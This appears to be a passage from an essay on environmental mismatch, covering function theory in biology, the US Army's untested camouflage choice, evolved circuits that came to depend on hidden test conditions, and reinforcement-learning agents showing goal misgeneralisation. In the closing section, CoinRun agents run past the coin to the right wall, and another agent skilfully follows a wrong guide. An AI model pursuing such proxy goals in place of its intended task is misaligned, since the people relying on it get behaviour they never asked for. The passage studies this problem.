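The same disagreement affects how one classifies mismatches. On a definition built from Neander's and Millikan's accounts of function, a mismatch is a change in the environment that prevents a trait from producing its selected effects, or makes it worse at producing them. Elisabeth Lloyd, David Sloan Wilson and Elliott Sober reserved the word for harmful cases in 2014, but this definition does not require harm. It therefore covers the escape reactions of mice that live where there are no cats, even though the mice benefit from the cats' absence. It also covers the pronghorn's surplus speed, if extinct predators did shape it. A drawback of the broader definition is that it does not distinguish a trait that never gets the chance to work from one that is tried and fails.

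Millikan's account also explains why some changes in the environment cause no mismatch. The function of a chameleon's skin mechanism is to match whatever surface the animal is on, so on a brown branch its function is to turn the chameleon brown. A honeybee's dance may send other bees 100 metres north today and 100 metres south tomorrow, but its lasting function is to guide them to nectar. When the flowers move, the dance changes, but there is a mismatch only if the bees no longer reach nectar.

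On this basis, mismatches fall into four types. In one, the trait fails to develop properly. For example, thalidomide taken during pregnancy could leave a child without properly formed hands, whose function is grasping. In another, the trait develops normally but does not work, as when soot blackened the trees and the pale peppered moth's wings no longer camouflaged it.

The other two types concern traits that respond to signals. In the first, an organism may misrepresent its surroundings. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets, which in the northern hemisphere pull them towards magnetic north and so down, away from the oxygen-rich surface. If these bacteria are moved to the southern hemisphere, the same pull takes them up into water with too much oxygen. In the second, an organism may represent its surroundings correctly but respond in a way that no longer achieves the result it used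 to. A wild cat stalks, pounces, kills and eats, and each step normally leads to the next. In a flat, a cat stalks shadows, pounces on string and eats from a dish, so one step no longer leads to the next.

The frog that snaps at pellets belongs to the third type if Millikan is right about what its signal means, and to the fourth if Neander is. The same question arises for the hare that turns white before the snow comes. If its hormonal signal means that snow is due, the signal is false in a late winter, but if it means only that the days are short, the signal is true and the white coat is the wrong response. Zimova and colleagues could measure how many more hares die when their coats don't match the ground without deciding what the signal means.

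## Army uniforms chosen without a test of concealment

Birds determined which peppered moths survived, and hunger would determine which frogs survived on a diet of pellets. People choose an army's uniforms, and they can choose a pattern before anyone has measured how well it hides a soldier. The US Army did this in 2004 with the Universal Camouflage Pattern, a pixelated design in grey, sand and green for use in woodland, desert and town. By 2009 soldiers in Afghanistan were complaining that it did not conceal them.

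### How the Army chose its pattern

Until 2002 all four American services wore two Army patterns, one for woodland and one for desert. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reconstructed what happened next in *Warfighter Support* (2012). In January 2003 the Army began work on a new uniform. It wanted better concealment, higher morale and a single pattern that performed acceptably in all three terrains. Development cost about $3.2 million. (A figure caption in the text version of the audit has $32 million, which cannot be right, because GAO puts the total for six uniform programmes at $12.5 million.)

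The Army's research centre at Natick, Massachusetts, was already testing candidate camouflage patterns. *Universal Camouflage for the Future Warrior*, by Dugas, Zupkofska and colleagues, describes 13 of them: three designs in four colour schemes each, and a contractor's pattern called Scorpion. Soldiers looked at people wearing the uniforms in woodland, desert and urban settings, by day and by night, and rated how well each uniform blended in by marking a 100-millimetre line. The team gave the three settings equal weight.

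Partway through, the team took on the new goal of finding a single pattern for all three terrains and adjusted the colours of the leading designs to suit. The winner was Desert All Over Brush, usually shortened to Desert Brush. The four finalists did not do badly in any terrain, but they fell short of the best possible performance in every one, which the team attributed to trying to blend in everywhere.

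The Universal Camouflage Pattern was not among the 13. GAO found that the office in charge of soldiers' equipment chose it before the Natick study was complete and without using the study's data. In March 2004 officials briefed the Chief of Staff, the Army's most senior officer, on the number of uniforms per soldier, their cost and the delivery schedule, but gave him no test results or risk assessment. He approved the pattern in June 2004, and the first uniforms went out in February 2005. Later in 2005, according to GAO, Natick finished its evaluation and recommended Desert Brush. Dugas and colleagues date their work from May 2001 to June 2004, so much of the evidence may already have existed when the Chief of Staff approved the pattern.

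Mortlock (2018), in *Operational Camouflage Pattern Case Study*, gives a more favourable account. He cites field tests at three bases in which the new uniform did as well as the old woodland one in woodland and nearly as well as the old desert one in desert. He also reports that it had the best average of 11 patterns, including Desert Brush and Scorpion, in tests with photographs. He gives no dates or scores. If these tests came after the approval, both accounts can be true, but the tests had no part in the decision. If they came before, GAO is wrong on its central point. That seems less likely, because the office that chose the pattern could not show GAO any performance report to support its choice.

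### The Marine Corps's two patterns

The Marine Corps had started in April 2000, and it too had aims besides concealment. It wanted a more durable uniform that was "uniquely Marine". Officials considered about 70 patterns, and test observers reduced these to eight. Patent problems helped cut the list to three, and the Corps's leaders picked two of these for field tests, a tiger-stripe pattern and a pixelated Canadian one. Observers gave the Canadian pattern an average of 5.0 out of 7 for concealment and the tiger stripe 4.16. GAO does not report how many observers there were or how much they disagreed, so it is hard to judge how much the difference means.

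The Marine Corps adopted the Canadian pattern as MARPAT, short for Marine Pattern, with one set of colours for woodland and another for desert. In 2001, 284 Marines tried out the uniform for an average of 22 days, and 97 per cent called it suitable for tactical use. Development cost $319,000, a tenth of what the Army spent.

The wish for a distinctive look did no obvious harm here, because the Corps also tested for concealment. It caused trouble later, when the Navy developed a desert uniform that looked much like the Marines'. The Corps objected, and the heads of the two services agreed that Navy SEALs and similar personnel could wear it. Some Navy construction and intelligence units then received woodland uniforms to wear in the desert.

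### The tests of 2009

Natick compared the Army's pattern with others in *Photosimulation Camouflage Detection Test* (NSRDEC, 2009). The team photographed people in each uniform, with their backs to the camera, in three desert, three urban and three woodland scenes, at distances of 25 to 400 metres (125 to 400 in the urban scenes). Each observer viewed one pattern in all nine scenes, from the farthest photograph to the nearest, and clicked on the figure when it became visible. The team calculated the distance at which half the observers could see each pattern. The final analysis covered 885 observers and 13 patterns. The table ranks seven of the patterns, with 1 as the hardest to see.

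| Pattern | Desert | Urban | Woodland |
|---|---|---|---|
| British desert | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| Marine desert | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Chinese woodland | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| Marine woodland | 11 | 12 | 2 |
| Desert Brush | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| MultiCam | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Universal Camouflage Pattern | 9 | 8 | 12 |

The specialised patterns did well in their own terrain and poorly in the opposite one. MultiCam, a commercial pattern derived from Scorpion, never ranked first but never ranked below sixth. The Universal Camouflage Pattern ranked in the lower half everywhere, and in woodland it ranked below three of the four desert patterns. In 108 comparisons, each with one rival in one scene, it did significantly better 11 times and significantly worse 62 times. GAO summarised the study as showing that the Universal Camouflage Pattern hid soldiers less well than the Marine, Syrian and Chinese patterns. For the Chinese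 pattern and the Marines' woodland version, that is true only in woodland.

The trade site Soldier Systems pointed out two weaknesses in the test. The buildings in the urban scenes were tan, which favoured desert patterns over grey ones, and everyone photographed wore a green helmet, which may have made some of them easier to spot. Neither weakness explains the result in woodland, where there were no tan buildings and a green helmet should have been least conspicuous.

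A uniform's rank for concealment also depends on the uniforms it is compared with. The Air Force reported that its new uniform never ranked lower than third out of six, but GAO noted that the other uniforms included desert patterns tested in a tropical forest and woodland patterns tested in desert scrub. Observers rated the Air Force uniform marginal or unsatisfactory in 11 of 19 tests. The uniform is also a case of mismatch, because the Air Force designed it in a heavy fabric for wear on home bases, and personnel found it too hot.

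Soldiers' opinions agreed with the photographs. Hepfinger, Stewardson and colleagues surveyed 2,043 soldiers who had worn the Universal Camouflage Pattern in Afghanistan (*Soldier Camouflage for Operation Enduring Freedom (OEF)*). On a scale from 0 (not at all effective) to 4 (extremely effective), soldiers who had served in the south gave it 0.8 and those in the east 0.9. They gave MultiCam 2.6 and 2.8 respectively, but because it was not their own pattern, they were judging how well it might have worked.

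In 2009 a congressional committee told the Defense Department to provide a uniform suited to Afghanistan. The Army chose MultiCam in February 2010 and in July began issuing it to soldiers going to Afghanistan. It estimated that the change would add more than $38.8 million in costs over two years. Soldiers elsewhere kept wearing the old pattern. The Army had about $3.8 billion worth of it in use or in stock.

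### When one pattern can serve two places

Any single pattern for both woodland and desert is a compromise, and the scoring formula from the first section gives an idea of when a compromise is worthwhile. Suppose one number describes a uniform's colour, the best values for the two terrains are equally far from zero on opposite sides, and the tolerance ω is 2. A compromise uniform has the value 0, and a specialist uniform has the best value for one of the terrains.

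| Best values | Uniform | Scores in the two terrains | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 and +3 | Compromise | 0.32 and 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| −3 and +3 | Specialist | 1 and 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| −1 and +1 | Compromise | 0.88 and 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| −1 and +1 | Specialist | 1 and 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.61 |

The compromise has the better average when the best values for the two places are close together, because it is nearly right in both. As the best values move further apart, the compromise becomes poor in both places. With this tolerance, once they are more than about 4.4 apart, the specialist has the better average despite being almost useless in one place.

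The average is the right measure if half the soldiers go to each terrain and the army adds up the results. If a line of animals meets both environments in turn, the scores should be multiplied, as with the coats in the first section, because only survivors of the first environment can breed in the second. If a score of 1 keeps a line's numbers steady and the best values are −3 and +3, a line of 100 specialists falls to about one after both environments, and a line of 100 compromisers falls to 11.

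The product favours the midpoint however far apart the best values are. Multiplying two scores from the formula means adding the squared distances inside the exponentials. If the best values are −d and +d, the sum for a uniform with value z is:

(z − d)² + (z + d)² = 2z² + 2d²

The environment fixes d, so the sum is smallest, and the product largest, when z is 0.

A soldier can be in the same position as the line of animals. Mortlock reports that soldiers in Afghanistan crossed several kinds of terrain in a single mission. If an enemy may be watching in each, the chance of staying unseen throughout is the product of the chances in each, so a pattern that fails badly in one terrain is a poor choice however well it works in the others. Troops who stay in one kind of terrain do better with a specialised pattern, if the army can supply several patterns and issue the right one.

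From July 2012 to March 2013, the Army tested sets of patterns from four companies. Each set had a woodland pattern, a desert pattern and a "transitional" one for terrain in between. In daytime photographs, the full sets blended in only 9 per cent better on average than the transitional patterns used alone in all terrain, and both were about equally hard to detect. The transitional patterns blended in 190 per cent better than the Universal Camouflage Pattern.

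A good compromise therefore gave up little, as in the lower half of the table, so being meant for every environment does not by itself explain why the Universal Camouflage Pattern failed. Mortlock blames its colours, which were too bright and were not earth tones. Real uniforms differ in more ways than one number can describe, so a pattern could be midway between woodland and desert in one respect and still be wrong for both in another.

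When the Army tested transitional patterns again in 2014, the top four scored about the same, so it decided on other grounds. Using MultiCam for everyone would have cost about $3.9 million a month in licence fees, and a new law limited the services' freedom to adopt new patterns. The Army chose another descendant of Scorpion and renamed it the Operational Camouflage Pattern. Choosing by cost did little harm to concealment, because the tests had already shown that the candidates were about equally good.

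### A forest pattern for Afghanistan

The United States also paid for the Afghan army's uniforms. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an American watchdog, examined them in *Afghan National Army* (2017). By 2007 Afghan soldiers wore a near copy of the American woodland uniform, which was so common in the region that enemy fighters could get it and mix with the army. The Afghan defence minister asked for something new. In February 2007 American officials found the website of HyperStealth, a Canadian camouflage company, and wrote to tell the company that the minister "liked what he saw". By May the ministry had chosen a pattern called Spec4ce Forest.

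Nobody tested the camouflage pattern for use in Afghanistan, where forest covers 2.1 per cent of the land. Between November 2008 and January 2017, the US Defense Department spent about $93.81 million on 1.36 million uniforms and some extra trousers. Natick told SIGAR that comparing several existing patterns for Afghanistan would have taken 26 weeks and cost $228,400, about 0.24 per cent of what the department spent.

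SIGAR concluded that neither government knew whether the pattern suited the country or made soldiers easier to see. It did not find that the pattern had failed. Natick had photographed a Spec4ce uniform for its 2009 study, and HyperStealth's president identifies that uniform as the Forest version. But Natick had no Spec4ce uniform available for the desert photographs, and dropped the pattern from the analysis.

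In *Afghanistan National Army uses Forest camouflage and Forests only cover two percent*, HyperStealth's president, Guy Cramer, replied to the criticism. He has an obvious interest, but some of his points are sound. Not all unforested land is bare desert, and he argues that much of the fighting took place among trees, crops and other vegetation. The survey of American soldiers gives this some support. They rated the Marines' woodland pattern at 1.8 in the east, twice the score of the Universal Camouflage Pattern, but at only 1.1 in the south. Soldier Systems added that SIGAR had criticised the Afghan army's woodland colours but not those of the Afghan police.

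SIGAR estimated that the uniforms cost up to $28 million more than necessary. Cramer puts the licence for the pattern at just over $3 million and attributes the rest to the more elaborate cut. SIGAR also named the cut as a cause, so the choice of an untested pattern does not account for the whole $28 million.

Cramer also argues that camouflage has a second purpose, to show which army a soldier belongs to. When Canadian troops went to Kabul in 2003, their general put them in green to distinguish them from the other foreign troops, most of whom wore tan. The Afghan specification had a similar aim, a unique uniform that was difficult to copy. Any of HyperStealth's six colour schemes might have met this aim, so it explains the choice of supplier better than the choice of forest colours. Cramer suggests that the ministry wanted something close to the old woodland uniform, but admits that he does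 not know.

### Criteria and motives

The records show some of the criteria behind these choices. The Army wanted a single pattern for three terrains, the Marine Corps wanted a distinctive uniform, and Afghan leaders wanted one that was hard to copy. The records also show that the Army chose its pattern without waiting for the results of its own study. They do not establish that the American and Afghan leaders cared more about looks than about hiding soldiers.

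The evidence doesn't establish that the Army's leaders were indifferent to concealment. It was one of their stated requirements, and they may have assumed that the new pattern would provide it. The officials GAO interviewed could not explain how the pattern was developed, but they were answering at least six years after the decision, and the people who made it may have had reasons that nobody wrote down.

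Mortlock writes that the success of the Marines' pixelated patterns influenced the Army. The Army's leaders may have thought such patterns hid soldiers better, or they may have wanted to look as modern as the Marines. Both motives lead to the same choice. Separating them, as Sober separated size from colour in his toy, would require knowing what the Army would have chosen if its leaders had known that the most modern-looking pattern hid soldiers badly.

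The gap in the record also makes it unclear whether the pattern's failure in Afghanistan counts as a mismatch. If nobody scored the pattern for concealment before choosing it, there was no earlier environment in which it had been shown to work, and the case resembles the sheepdogs that a breeder said he bred for herding but picked for their coats. If the tests that Mortlock cites came first and influenced the choice, the failure would be a mismatch, because the Army selected a pattern that did well in desert and urban trials while it was fighting in Iraq, then used the pattern in greener and more varied country. The 2009 results count against this second account, since the pattern ranked only ninth of 13 in the desert and eighth in town.

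## Circuits and camouflage patterns evolved by computer

It is unclear from the Army's records whether anyone measured how well the Universal Camouflage Pattern hid soldiers before officials chose it. An *evolutionary algorithm*, a computer program that designs things by imitating natural selection, by contrast scores every design by a rule the programmer wrote in advance. Even so, the winning designs have often depended on conditions that nobody knew were part of the test.

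The program starts with a population of designs, often random ones, and stores each as a string of symbols. It tests and scores every design, then fills a new population with copies, making more copies of the designs that scored well. It changes a few symbols in the copies at random and sometimes joins part of one string to part of another, much as offspring combine the genes of two parents. The program repeats this cycle, often for thousands of generations. The programmer needs to know how to score a design but doesn't need to know how a good one would work.

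### A chip that tells two tones apart

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used this method on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of many small cells. A computer can turn it into a different circuit by rewriting the bits in the chip's memory. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes how he tested every design on a real chip instead of in a simulation, so that selection could act on anything the silicon did.

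Thompson used a corner of the chip measuring 10 cells by 10. A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did with its inputs and how it passed signals to its four neighbours. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally include a clock or another timing component, but he provided none. The cells react in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, and many people thought the task impossible.

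Each test consisted of five half-second bursts of each tone, in random order. The score was essentially the difference between two averages:

score ∝ |V₁ − V₁₀|

Here V₁ is the average output voltage during the 1 kHz tone and V₁₀ is the average during the 10 kHz tone. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so the output could be high for either tone. Between generations 1,400 and 2,800, the best circuits switched which tone produced the high output.

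Thompson had to adjust the scoring before this worked. The device that measured the output responded slightly differently to the two tones, so a circuit that just passed its input through got a small score, and the population could get stuck with such circuits. He weighted the two averages so that these circuits would score zero.

The population had 50 designs. The program copied the best one unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, changing an average of 2.7 bits in each. The best of the original random designs gave 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220 the best circuit was roughly copying its input to its output, and by generation 3,500 its output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped after 5,000 generations, which had taken two to three weeks.

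### Cells that mattered without being connected

Thompson tested which cells the final circuit needed by fixing their outputs at constant values, one after another, and leaving each one fixed if performance did not suffer. The circuit needed only 32 of its 100 cells. A few of these 32 had no chain of connections to the output.

Holding one of the unconnected cells in the top-left corner constant had only a small effect, such as stray pulses or a short delay, but doing the same to another severely damaged the circuit's performance, even though that cell's output was not connected to anything. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits*, a popular account of the experiment, overstates Thompson's result by implying that the circuit failed when any one of these cells was disabled.

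Thompson suggested that the cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. The cells probably matter because they slightly alter the delays of signals whose timing is critical. They lie beside the paths of those signals, and changing the delays on those paths in a simulation causes similar faults. A digital designer avoids relying on effects like these. The chip's makers intended each cell to be a logic gate, with an output that is either fully high or fully low, but the score did not depend on whether the circuit used the cells that way.

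The circuit also depended on temperature. During the experiment the chip had stayed within about 5 °C of 31 °C, and the finished circuit worked perfectly across that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. At 43 °C the output for the 10 kHz tone, which should have been a steady 5 volts, occasionally dropped to 0 for a moment. At 23.5 °C the output for the 1 kHz tone jumped briefly to 5 volts. Delays in silicon change with temperature, and the circuit had no other way to measure time.

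When Thompson loaded the circuit into a different part of the same chip, its performance fell by about 7 per cent. It also did worse on another chip of the same type. These failures were modest, and the circuit also worked in some conditions outside those used for selection. Selection had involved only two frequencies, but at its normal temperature the circuit gave a steady 5 volts for every tone he tried above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for those below 1.6 kHz.

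The population adapted quickly to the new part of the chip. One of its other designs already scored within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and after 100 more generations the best design was perfect. When Thompson moved this new population back to the original cells, the design that had been best in the new location again performed worse, though another one in the population worked perfectly.

### An oscillator that picked up radio

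Paul Layzell, who also worked at Sussex, built a board on which a computer could connect transistors in almost any arrangement. He used it to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a regularly repeating signal. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes an attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator using ten transistors and no capacitors, the components that usually set an oscillator's timing.

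Randomly connected transistors hardly ever oscillate, so scoring circuits on frequency alone gave selection nothing to start from. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Bird and Layzell concluded that these were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The test took 20 readings over two thousandths of a second, and the signals were steady enough for that long to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the board served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high resistance that such a receiver needs. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when somebody brought a hand close.

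The successful oscillators also had hidden requirements. When Layzell replaced the transistors with others of the same type, the frequency changed by up to 30 per cent. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading the design restored the oscillation whether or not the iron was plugged in, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order, perhaps because that order left a particular electric charge on the board. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while the oscilloscope was attached, because current flowed to earth through it.

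*Evolution in Materio* reports a similar dependence on what had happened just before a test, in a tone discriminator evolved in the liquid crystal of a display panel. When the experimenters reloaded a design that had worked, it failed, but the behaviour returned after the population evolved for two or three more generations.

Bird and Layzell regarded the radio as a sensor that the circuit had built for itself. They argued that a simulated circuit is practically unable to evolve a new sense, because the programmer decides in advance which parts of the surroundings can affect it. Real transistors respond to many influences that nobody has listed. The only earlier example they gave of a device that built its own sensors was demonstrated by the cyberneticist Gordon Pask in 1958. He rewarded threads of iron growing in a chemical solution with extra current, and in about half a day they could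 distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. But a circuit that evolves to use a new signal may also come to depend on it. An oscillator that works by receiving a radio signal from a nearby source will not work in a building without that source.

### Camouflage evolved on photographs

Craig Reynolds's *Coevolution of Camouflage* (2023) describes a simulation in which the selection environment is a set of photographs. The prey are flat discs with computer-generated patterns, and the predators are neural networks (programs that learn from examples) that look for the discs. The simulation used 400 prey and 40 predators, and a typical run had 12,000 steps.

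At each step, the program takes a random piece of one photograph and places three prey on it. Three predators each guess where the most conspicuous prey is. If the closest guess lands on a prey, that prey dies and a new one replaces it, combining the patterns of the other two with small random changes. The least accurate predator may starve if it has succeeded in fewer than 40 per cent of its last 20 hunts. The predators also learn during their lives, each from up to 500 of the pictures in which it has hunted, so they get better at finding the prey.

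The evolved patterns depend on the colours in the photographs and the size at which leaves or stones appear. In one set, Reynolds photographed fallen oak leaves from the same height each time, so most patches looked alike and good camouflage evolved easily. A set showing yellow flowers on a green bush was much harder because its patches differ more, and a disc that blends in with the flowers can stand out against the leaves. The Army faced the same problem with woodland and desert. Reynolds estimates that perhaps a half or a third of runs succeed on a hard set.

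The patterns also depend on how much detail the predators can see. The networks receive a reduced copy of each picture, in which a disc is about 25 pixels across, a quarter of its original width. Details lost in the reduction cannot help or harm the prey, although a person looking at the full picture might notice them. Some of the patterns also briefly fool people, so they are not suited to the networks alone. But Reynolds chose his published examples by eye, and he presents the work as a demonstration that such a system can produce camouflage, not as a measurement of how well it does so.

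In early versions, the predators often guessed the centre of the picture, which is the average of all the positions where prey might be. Reynolds stopped the program from placing prey near the centre, so a predator that always guessed the centre would catch nothing. He called the habit a bug that deserved a better solution, since his change removed the reward for guessing the centre but did not explain why the networks had learned to do it.

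### Why designs depend on the test bench

These designs all came to depend on details of the tests for the same reason. Let f(d, e) be the score of design d in conditions e. If every test takes place in the same conditions, e₀, the algorithm ranks designs by f(d, e₀) alone, so a circuit loses no points if it would fail in the next room. Besides the designs that work everywhere, many work only on the test bench, and a search that tests designs only there is likely to find one of those. A design can come to depend on a regularity that the designer doesn't know exists, as long as the regularity affects the score.

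For the same reason, a game agent trained on levels where the coin is always at the far right can score well by running right. A simulation's regularities come from its program and may not exist in the real world. Hackaday's *On Not Designing Circuits with Evolutionary Algorithms* (2012) describes a hobbyist's transistor circuit that worked well in simulation. The algorithm had never checked the current through the transistors, and the hobbyist said a real copy of the circuit would have burned them out.

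Dependence on the surroundings can be hard to tell apart from a flaw in the score. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved a circuit to pulse at a chosen frequency. They scored each circuit by counting its pulses in one second and comparing the total with the target. The winning circuit came close to the right number but spaced its pulses unevenly, because the score did not measure spacing. The uneven beat came from this flaw in the score, not from a mismatch, since it had earned full marks in the selection environment too.

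### Scoring designs in varied conditions

The obvious remedy is to test each design in several sets of conditions and average the results:

S(d) = [f(d, e₁) + f(d, e₂) + … + f(d, eₙ)] / n

Suppose one circuit scores 1 on a particular chip and 0.5 on nine others, while a second circuit scores 0.9 on all ten. A test on that chip alone favours the first circuit, but selection on the average over all ten chips favours the second, which averages 0.9 against 0.55 despite scoring 0.1 lower on the original chip. A circuit can still have a high average and fail completely on one chip in ten, so a maker who needs every copy to work should score designs by their worst result.

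Thompson's first experiment gave some evidence for this remedy. The laboratory's temperature varied while the circuits evolved, and the final circuit worked across that whole range. He proposed extending the principle to about ten chips from separate batches, kept at different temperatures by heat pumps and run at different supply voltages. The chips would run at the same time, so the tests would take no longer. According to Whitley and colleagues, he later built such an apparatus, the "Evolvatron", to make the final circuits more robust.

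Chips of the same type differ enough to matter. Whitley and colleagues loaded the same simple hand-designed oscillator into four of them, and its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6 per cent. A circuit that relies on the exact delays in one chip would therefore have different timing in another.

Researchers who evolve robot controllers usually vary the conditions by adding noise to a simulation. In 1995 Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey evolved controllers that steered a small two-wheeled robot towards light or around obstacles, using several levels of simulated noise, and then tested them on the real robot. Behaviour carried over to the real robot best when the simulated noise was about as strong as the real noise. Stronger noise did not help further, because a controller can come to rely on noise just as it can on a steady signal.

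How much performance a general design gives up depends on what a specialised one gains from its particular conditions. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that his circuit took up much less silicon than a conventional design would, partly because it could use effects that designers exclude. A circuit that has to work on every chip cannot use an effect found on only one, so it may need more cells. Bird and Layzell compare this with organisms, which tend to specialise where conditions hardly vary and to evolve general solutions where conditions vary a lot. Thompson hoped that evolution could find a general design more easily than a specialised one if the tests were varied enough, but he did not think success was certain.

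Varied tests also protect only against dependence on the conditions that vary. Ten chips tested at ten temperatures in one laboratory are all near the same computers, so a circuit that picks up radio signals from those computers could score well on every chip.

### Evolving again when conditions change

Another approach is to accept a specialised circuit and replace it when conditions change. Tech Briefs, which reports on NASA engineering, describes a proposal to do this in space, where electronics may have to work below −220 °C or above 470 °C. Engineers usually toughen the individual components, but these still last only a limited time in such conditions. Under the proposal, an evolutionary algorithm would redesign the circuit on the spot, testing populations of circuits and improving them by connecting and disconnecting components. This could suit a spacecraft that nobody can repair, but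 the spacecraft would have to carry equipment for testing new designs that could survive the same temperatures.

Experiments like Thompson's became difficult soon after he evolved the tone circuit. His method needed a chip whose manufacturer published what every configuration bit did. The manufacturer discontinued that chip, and the industry moved to secret, encrypted configuration formats. Whitley and colleagues think the loss of the chip contributed more to the field's decline than slow tests and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits, which other researchers have blamed. Their work became possible after hobbyists and researchers worked out the format of a newer chip, the Lattice iCE40.

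In 2022 *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* repeated the tone experiment on an iCE40 and again produced a working discriminator. The new equipment could load designs more than 130 times as fast as earlier approaches, which makes it more practical to test each design in many conditions.

*Real Time Evolvable Hardware for Optimal Reconfiguration of Cusp-Like Pulse Shapers* (2024) applies evolution to a circuit already in use. The circuit turns a pulse that fades gradually into a symmetrical one, and its best settings depend on how quickly the incoming pulse fades. When the measured quality of the output drops, the hardware starts evolving again, so selection takes place under the circuit's current operating conditions. A fault that does not lower the measured quality would not trigger any change.

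## Game agents and language models outside their training conditions

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward for certain results. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the agent to make actions that led to more reward more likely. Like an evolved circuit, a trained agent can come to depend on features of the training conditions that its designers never meant to reward.

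### A coin that was always on the right

CoinRun is a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles and moving monsters to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle or monster ends the level, and only the coin earns a reward. A computer generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others.

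Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 game levels with a coin at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place within reach. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they often missed the coin and carried on to the right-hand end.

This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. Running right was a *proxy* for collecting the coin, a feature that coincided with the intended goal in training but could differ from it elsewhere. The reward was correct, because the agent received it only for collecting the coin. The case of the sheepdogs is different because their breeder chose them for their coats, so the score was wrong from the start.

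Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. Their trained agent collected the coin 59.13 per cent of the time. A program that moved and jumped to the right at random collected it 55.50 per cent of the time, because the coin often lay in its path. With so many levels, chance cannot explain the gap, but the trained agent was also better at avoiding monsters and lava, so it may have collected more coins only because it survived longer. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

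Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, how often an agent would hit the coin if the agent could not see it. Their agents hit the coin somewhat more often than that, so the coin may have influenced them slightly.

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents ran past it much less often in the test. Higher percentages reduced this further.

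Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the goal after training. Their company's algorithm used images from 50 of the new levels, without any rewards, to produce two candidate goals that both fitted the original training. A person picked the right one, and the agent trained on it in the new levels and then collected 71.70 per cent of the coins. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, with no help from a person, collected 65.42 per cent. They claim to have solved goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, but the better agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. They give no figure for an agent trained with randomly placed coins from the start, so it is unclear how many of the missed coins were hard to reach.

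### What the agents had learned

The training levels had a wall at the right-hand end, so an agent that headed for the wall would have behaved like one that just ran right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to tell the two kinds of agent apart. Their agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time.

The training method also used a second network, called the critic, to estimate how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and hardly changed when the researchers added or removed the coin. The critic had therefore learned to associate reward with the wall, while the network that controlled the agent had learned to run right, and neither had learned to treat the coin as the goal.

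In another test, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Langosco and colleagues then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, so colour had mattered more than shape. The training rewards had favoured neither feature, because every rewarded object had both.

Agents can learn a proxy even when it doesn't match the goal perfectly in training. In one game, agents earned a reward for each chest opened, and each chest used up a key. They trained with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. The researchers suggest that agents tend to learn proxies that are simpler than the goal or that turn up more often, as keys do.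 They compare this with the human liking for food and love.

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains capable in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal, so an agent that breaks down does not count. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, illustrate the difference with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it could follow a bot that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the bot with one that took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and lost more points than it would have by standing still, although it could observe its losses.

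### Goals that training cannot separate

The original CoinRun levels have what Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call *goal-environment ambiguity*. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are best for both goals in all the training conditions. (A *policy* is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation.) A pond in which every small dark moving thing is a fly is ambiguous in much the same way.

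They prove a lemma about training methods that may produce any agent that performs optimally in training. If the training environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and another one, and the best policies for the other goal do very badly on the intended one in some new conditions, then such a method may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in those conditions. The proof is short because an agent with the wrong goal can also perform optimally in training.

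The lemma establishes a possibility but not its likelihood. Real training methods are more likely to produce some agents than others that score equally well. When Langosco and colleagues repeated the CoinRun training from different random starting points, the result was consistent, so their method had a bias, which happened to be towards running right.

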